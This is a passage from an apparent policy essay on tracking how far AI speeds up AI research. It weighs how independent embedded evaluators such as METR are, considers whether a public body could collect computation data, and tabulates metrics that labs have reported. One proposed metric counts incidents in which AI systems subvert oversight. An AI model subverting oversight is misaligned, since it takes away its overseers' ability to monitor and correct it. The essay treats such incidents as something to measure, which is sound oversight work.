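A permanent organisation that received the same data from every lab would serve trend research best. It could correct for differences between tokenizers, count computation in the same way everywhere and compare the labs with each other. It could reanalyse old data when a better method appeared. The public would still have to trust its calculations, and thieves would have one target instead of several. However, the organisation would not need training recipes or model parameters.

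The value of an embedded evaluator depends on its independence. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

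METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, which counts against the idea that it simply goes along with the company. Measuring a trend also takes less authority than stopping a dangerous project. But METR's access depends on an agreement, whereas bank supervisors have a legal right to see a bank's books every year. The risk that a lab withdraws access is especially serious for trend research, because a series with a missing year may be useless for working out when progress sped up.

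A public authority would solve that problem. The EU's AI Office comes closest, since it can already demand training computation and evaluation results from every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. The AI Act requires the office to protect trade secrets, but publishing the average growth rate of computation across providers would reveal none. The office would need little more than a regular request in a standard format and a few statisticians. Those requests would not cover research compute or unreleased models, so data on these would have to come from the labs' own disclosures or from evaluators inside the labs.

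### A standard list of measures

Any of these designs would work better if labs agreed on what to report, especially on the role of AI in their own research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics including the share of research spending that goes to capital (such as chips) instead of labour, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight. Cunningham and colleagues list mainly economic metrics, while Kaplan lists mainly measures of what models can do. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR also asked for indicators that would give earlier warning of progress.

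Labs already publish some of the items, though seldom in a form that an analyst can use for a trend:

| Measure | What labs have reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Anthropic: more than 80% of merged code | A common definition of AI-written code |
| Code merged per person | Anthropic: quarterly since 2021, up eightfold | The quality and length of the code |
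| Success on the hardest coding tasks | Anthropic: 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | The tasks, or an outside check of them |
| Speed-up of training code by a new model | Anthropic: about 3× in May 2025, 52× in April 2026 | The effect on whole training runs |
| AI labour in research | OpenAI: 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | The value of an agent's workday |
| Computation for internal AI coding | OpenAI: share up 100-fold in six months | The starting share |
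| Overall speed-up of research from AI | Anthropic: less than 2× in August 2026 | The estimate and its range |
| Share of research spending on running AI | Cunningham and colleagues found no data | The figure itself |

Tom's Hardware, which reports the figures on difficult tasks and training code, notes that all of Anthropic's numbers were self-reported and unaudited. The training-code test may be the most useful, because Anthropic repeats it with each new model. But a 52-fold speedup in one piece of code does not mean that research is 52 times as fast, and a test on which models improve that quickly may soon reach its limit. According to Benzinga (2026), the most concrete task-based tests in Anthropic's risk report had begun to saturate, which made the company less confident that AI had not yet doubled its research speed.

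Some measures can be interpreted only alongside others. One example comes from a discussion of Kwa's estimate, which is based on Anthropic's code output. Suppose that researchers spend half their time writing code, and that every project needs the same proportions of coding and other work. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could complete at most twice as many projects and write at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that they now write more code for each project, have shifted towards projects that need more code, or have also sped up their other work. Figures on how researchers spend their time, which line counts don't provide, would help to tell these explanations apart.

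The dates of internal access are the easiest data for a lab to add. Anthropic marked both the internal and the public release of Mythos Preview on its chart of code output, but only the public release of the other models. Publishing the missing dates would reveal nothing about how Anthropic trained those models.
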